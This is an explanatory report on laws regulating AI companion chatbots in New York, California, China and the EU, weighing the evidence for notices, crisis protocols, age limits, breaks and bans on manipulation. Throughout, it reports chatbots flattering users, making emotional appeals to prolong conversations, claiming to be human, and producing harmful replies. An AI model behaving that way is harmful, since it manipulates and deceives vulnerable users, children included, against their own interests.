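New York's first companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A company could perhaps escape the definition by removing any one of these features. The law also exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for research, technical help or efficiency, so it might not cover general assistants.

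The New York State Senate's *Section 1701* (2025) requires a companion chatbot to have a protocol for detecting suicidal statements and referring the user to crisis services. *Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice that the user is not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and then every three hours. The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

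Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans twelve categories of "unsafe AI companion features" for minors and for anyone whose age the company has not checked. In a summary written before the signing, the law firm Fox Rothschild listed categories including flattery or sycophancy, emotional appeals, and suggestions that the AI has a relationship with the user.

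This law covers far more chatbots than the first. Its definition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), includes any generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in conversation. A customer service or research bot is exempt only if it cannot discuss anything else, so the law would probably cover ChatGPT. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that penalties could also include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data.

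Many other states have imposed similar duties. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that twelve states had passed by September 2026, three of which were already in effect. All twelve require disclosure and a crisis protocol. Ten add protections for minors, which generally include measures against emotional manipulation and against maximizing engagement, for example with points or rewards.

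### China and the European Union

China's measures on human-like interactive AI took effect on 15 July 2026 and protect adults as well as children. Just Security reports that providers may not cater excessively to users in ways that cause emotional dependence or damage their real relationships, and may not emotionally manipulate users into decisions against their own interests. Providers also may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and they need a parent's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14.

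Accounts of the break reminder differ. According to Just Security, it appears after two hours of continuous use for users of any age. Sixth Tone describes a reminder every two hours for users the platform considers overly reliant.

The authorities are responsible for enforcement. Five agencies issued the measures, including the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The rules immediately led Alibaba and ByteDance to disable persona features in their chatbots, as Caixin's *China’s First AI Companion Rules to Curb Addiction, Protect Minors* (2026) reports.

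The European Union's ban covers more but has stricter conditions. Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. For the ban to apply, the technique must materially impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. National authorities enforce both bans, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

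A chatbot that persuades a sick man to stop taking his medicine might meet this test. A single message urging him to keep chatting for another minute probably would not, although thousands of such messages might add up to a serious problem. Companies could also dispute whether a technique is "purposefully" manipulative if the model learned it from novels or users' ratings.

### Notices, or changes to the training

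These duties act on different things.

| Duty | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | New York's notice every three hours | Adds a notice |
| Crisis response | SB 243's suicide protocol | Adds a referral and may change some replies |
| Age limits | China's ban on virtual partners for minors | Restricts who can use a persona |
| Breaks | SB 1119's limit of two hours a day | Reduces time spent; a reminder only adds a notice |
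| Limits on manipulation | New York's ban on flattering minors | Changes replies, and so probably the training |

None of the California, New York or EU rules forbids companies from training models to prolong conversations or increase retention. China's rules may come closer to a ban, because they require providers to prevent designs that encourage addictive use, according to CADE's *China introduces rules for AI companion services and emotional interaction*.

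A ban on certain replies still affects training indirectly. Chai scored several replies and sent the one most likely to keep the user talking. A company in the same position could subtract a penalty from replies that might break the law:

$$R' = R - pV$$

Here $R$ is the engagement score, $V$ is 1 if a filter flags the reply and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the penalty. In the invented example of the failed driving test, the reply "I've been thinking about you all morning" scored 0.86. If the user is a child, a filter might flag it as a claim to have feelings. With a penalty of 0.5, its score falls to 0.36, and the chatbot sends "You can book another one" (0.58) instead. The ban removes the manipulative reply, but the company still selects for engagement, so the chatbot still doesn't send the reply that told her to get some rest (0.44).

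### Do reminders reduce attachment?

Apparently nobody has tested the legally required reminders in a randomized trial with users of companion apps, so the evidence is indirect, and most of it is discouraging. Weizenbaum's secretary and Kirk's participants all knew they were talking to a program, and it affected them anyway. Reminding people that a chatbot is a program cannot do much if they already know it.

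Some people believe chatbots that claim to be human. Thongbue Wongbandue believed "Big sis Billie" when it said it was real, despite the "AI" label under its name. A ban on such claims would probably have helped him more than another label. Tobey and colleagues report that Washington's law, due to take effect in 2027, requires companies to stop chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, while several other states require this only for minors.

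Reminders that appear after two or three hours also come too late for a typical session on Chai, which reports an average of 90 minutes. Someone who talks to a companion for 90 minutes every evening would spend about 550 hours a year with it without seeing a reminder. This person would see New York's notice at the start of a conversation, but the wording would soon be familiar.

Liu Xiaochun of the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told reporters that reminders could help users distinguish virtual interactions from real relationships, according to CADE. That is plausible for users who are confused about what the chatbot is, but a person can understand the difference and still prefer the chatbot. A reminder might even hurt a lonely person who turns to a companion chatbot because nobody else is available. A trial could test these effects by comparing no reminder, a factual notice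 and a suggestion to call a friend, then measuring attachment and time with other people a month later.

### Evidence on the other duties

A crisis protocol can help if it changes what the model writes, as OpenAI's retraining of GPT-5 apparently did. Referring users to help is weaker protection on its own. OpenAI says ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to help many times, and Chai's app kept producing harmful replies after the company added a help message.

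From July 2027, SB 243 will require companies to report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. A high number could mean good detection, many distressed users or too many false alarms, so the counts won't show which chatbots are safest. SB 1119 goes further by requiring companies to act when a child is in imminent danger. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies must alert parents, but the law lets them connect the child directly to a helpline instead.

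Age limits can protect only some of the people at risk, since three of the five best-known cases of death or violence involved adults. The limits also depend on knowing who is a child. SB 243 protects only those users the company knows are minors, so companies have little reason to find out users' ages. Both newer laws require companies to either check ages or extend the protections to everyone. In New York, providers must offer a way to verify age without a government ID and delete the age data afterwards, according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

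Firm time limits have slightly better support than reminders. Kraut and Yang found that a break from AI assistants reduced loneliness, but their participants were ChatGPT users who stopped completely. A child with a two-hour limit might instead open a second app. A one-hour session limit would at least remove the reward for keeping a child talking past an hour, though not the reward for bringing the child back the next day.

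Bans on manipulation best match the evidence on what influences people, but what they cover depends on their wording. The most effective farewell message, "one more thing", works through curiosity, so a rule against emotional appeals might not cover it, but SB 1119's rule against discouraging breaks might. New York's ban on sycophancy would probably cover the flat-toned agreement in Cheng's experiments, such as a calm reply that the user did nothing wrong, but California's ban on excessive praise might not.

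### Objections to regulating warmth

Lawyers have complained that SB 243's definitions are vague since before it passed. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned that the bill could cover a business assistant just because customers might also use it for companionship. The final text only partly fixed this, because its exemption applies only to bots that serve solely as business assistants. Researchers also disagree about how to define warmth, including whether emojis count.

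The laws avoid some of this difficulty by listing acts instead of forbidding warmth. It is fairly easy to check whether a chatbot claimed to be human, but harder to judge whether its praise was out of proportion, so a cautious company might make its chatbot cold to children to be safe. New York's ban on outputs presented as the AI's personal opinions could have the same effect.

Many adults value companion chatbots, and Kirk's trial found no clear average harm to well-being that would justify taking them away. California and New York mostly don't restrict adults' use, but adults who refuse an age check may get the children's version. China's measures restrict what adults can use, and nobody seems to have measured how users there reacted when personas disappeared. The response to Replika's update suggests some would have been distressed. A law could reduce this distress by giving existing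 users notice and time to adjust.

A ban may also take support away from children who have few other sources of it. This concern helped defeat the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), a stricter bill that would have banned offering minors a companion chatbot foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Almost any language model can produce a harmful reply if someone tries hard enough, and Newsom vetoed the bill because he was concerned it might amount to a total ban for minors. SB 1119 instead calls for reasonable measures, and it explicitly allows chatbots to give children suitable information about abuse, neglect and bullying. Connecticut has nevertheless adopted a test based on what a chatbot can do, according to Tobey and colleagues.

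In the United States, companies may argue that the Constitution protects a chatbot's replies as speech. A law requiring a factual notice is easier to defend than a ban on flattery, because the ban restricts particular content. Limits on session length and push notifications fall in between. In May 2025, the judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that early stage. The case settled before any appeals court ruled, so the question remains open.

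Enforcement is hardest when small developers or individuals can easily copy a persona. SB 243 covers companies of any size, anywhere in the world, that serve Californians, as creativitymachine points out in *Regulating AI “Companion Chatbots”*. But collecting damages from a tiny foreign developer may be impossible, and there is no company to sue when someone runs an open model on their own laptop. Large markets still have some power over small firms. An Italian order led Luka to change Replika worldwide, and Chai stopped offering free access in Australia after the regulator questioned it. Rules on conduct can therefore reach most people who use popular apps, even if determined users can avoid them.

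New York's second law faced significant opposition from technology and business groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, answered that legislators had to act to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's. The state Assembly passed the bill unanimously.

### Voluntary measures

Some companies have supported regulation. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, OpenAI backed SB 1119. It had earlier proposed a ballot measure on chatbots with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, but the two dropped it in favor of legislation. Children's advocates argued for stricter rules in a letter, published by the University of San Diego, that quotes Anthropic's wish to discourage "emotional dependency" and a warning in an OpenAI study that an engaging chatbot may manipulate users'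 social and emotional needs.

OpenAI also tested how GPT-5 handles emotional reliance. In its October 2025 test of difficult conversations, 97% of the updated model's replies met the company's standards, up from 50% for the August version. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. The result is encouraging because the company tested for a trait that a limit on capability would miss. But OpenAI wrote the standards and scored the replies, and better replies in a test do not show that users became less dependent.

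ChatGPT's controls for warmth and enthusiasm are harder to assess, because they let someone who dislikes flattery turn it down but also let a lonely person turn the warmth up. In Kirk's trial, a moderate amount of relationship-seeking had the largest effect on attachment, so even a moderate setting could be the most habit-forming. A company could test this by randomly varying the default and following users for several months.

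Voluntary measures last only as long as the company wants them to. When Character.AI went bankrupt, 40 state attorneys general filed a notice with the court. They were concerned that the company's limits for minors were incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).
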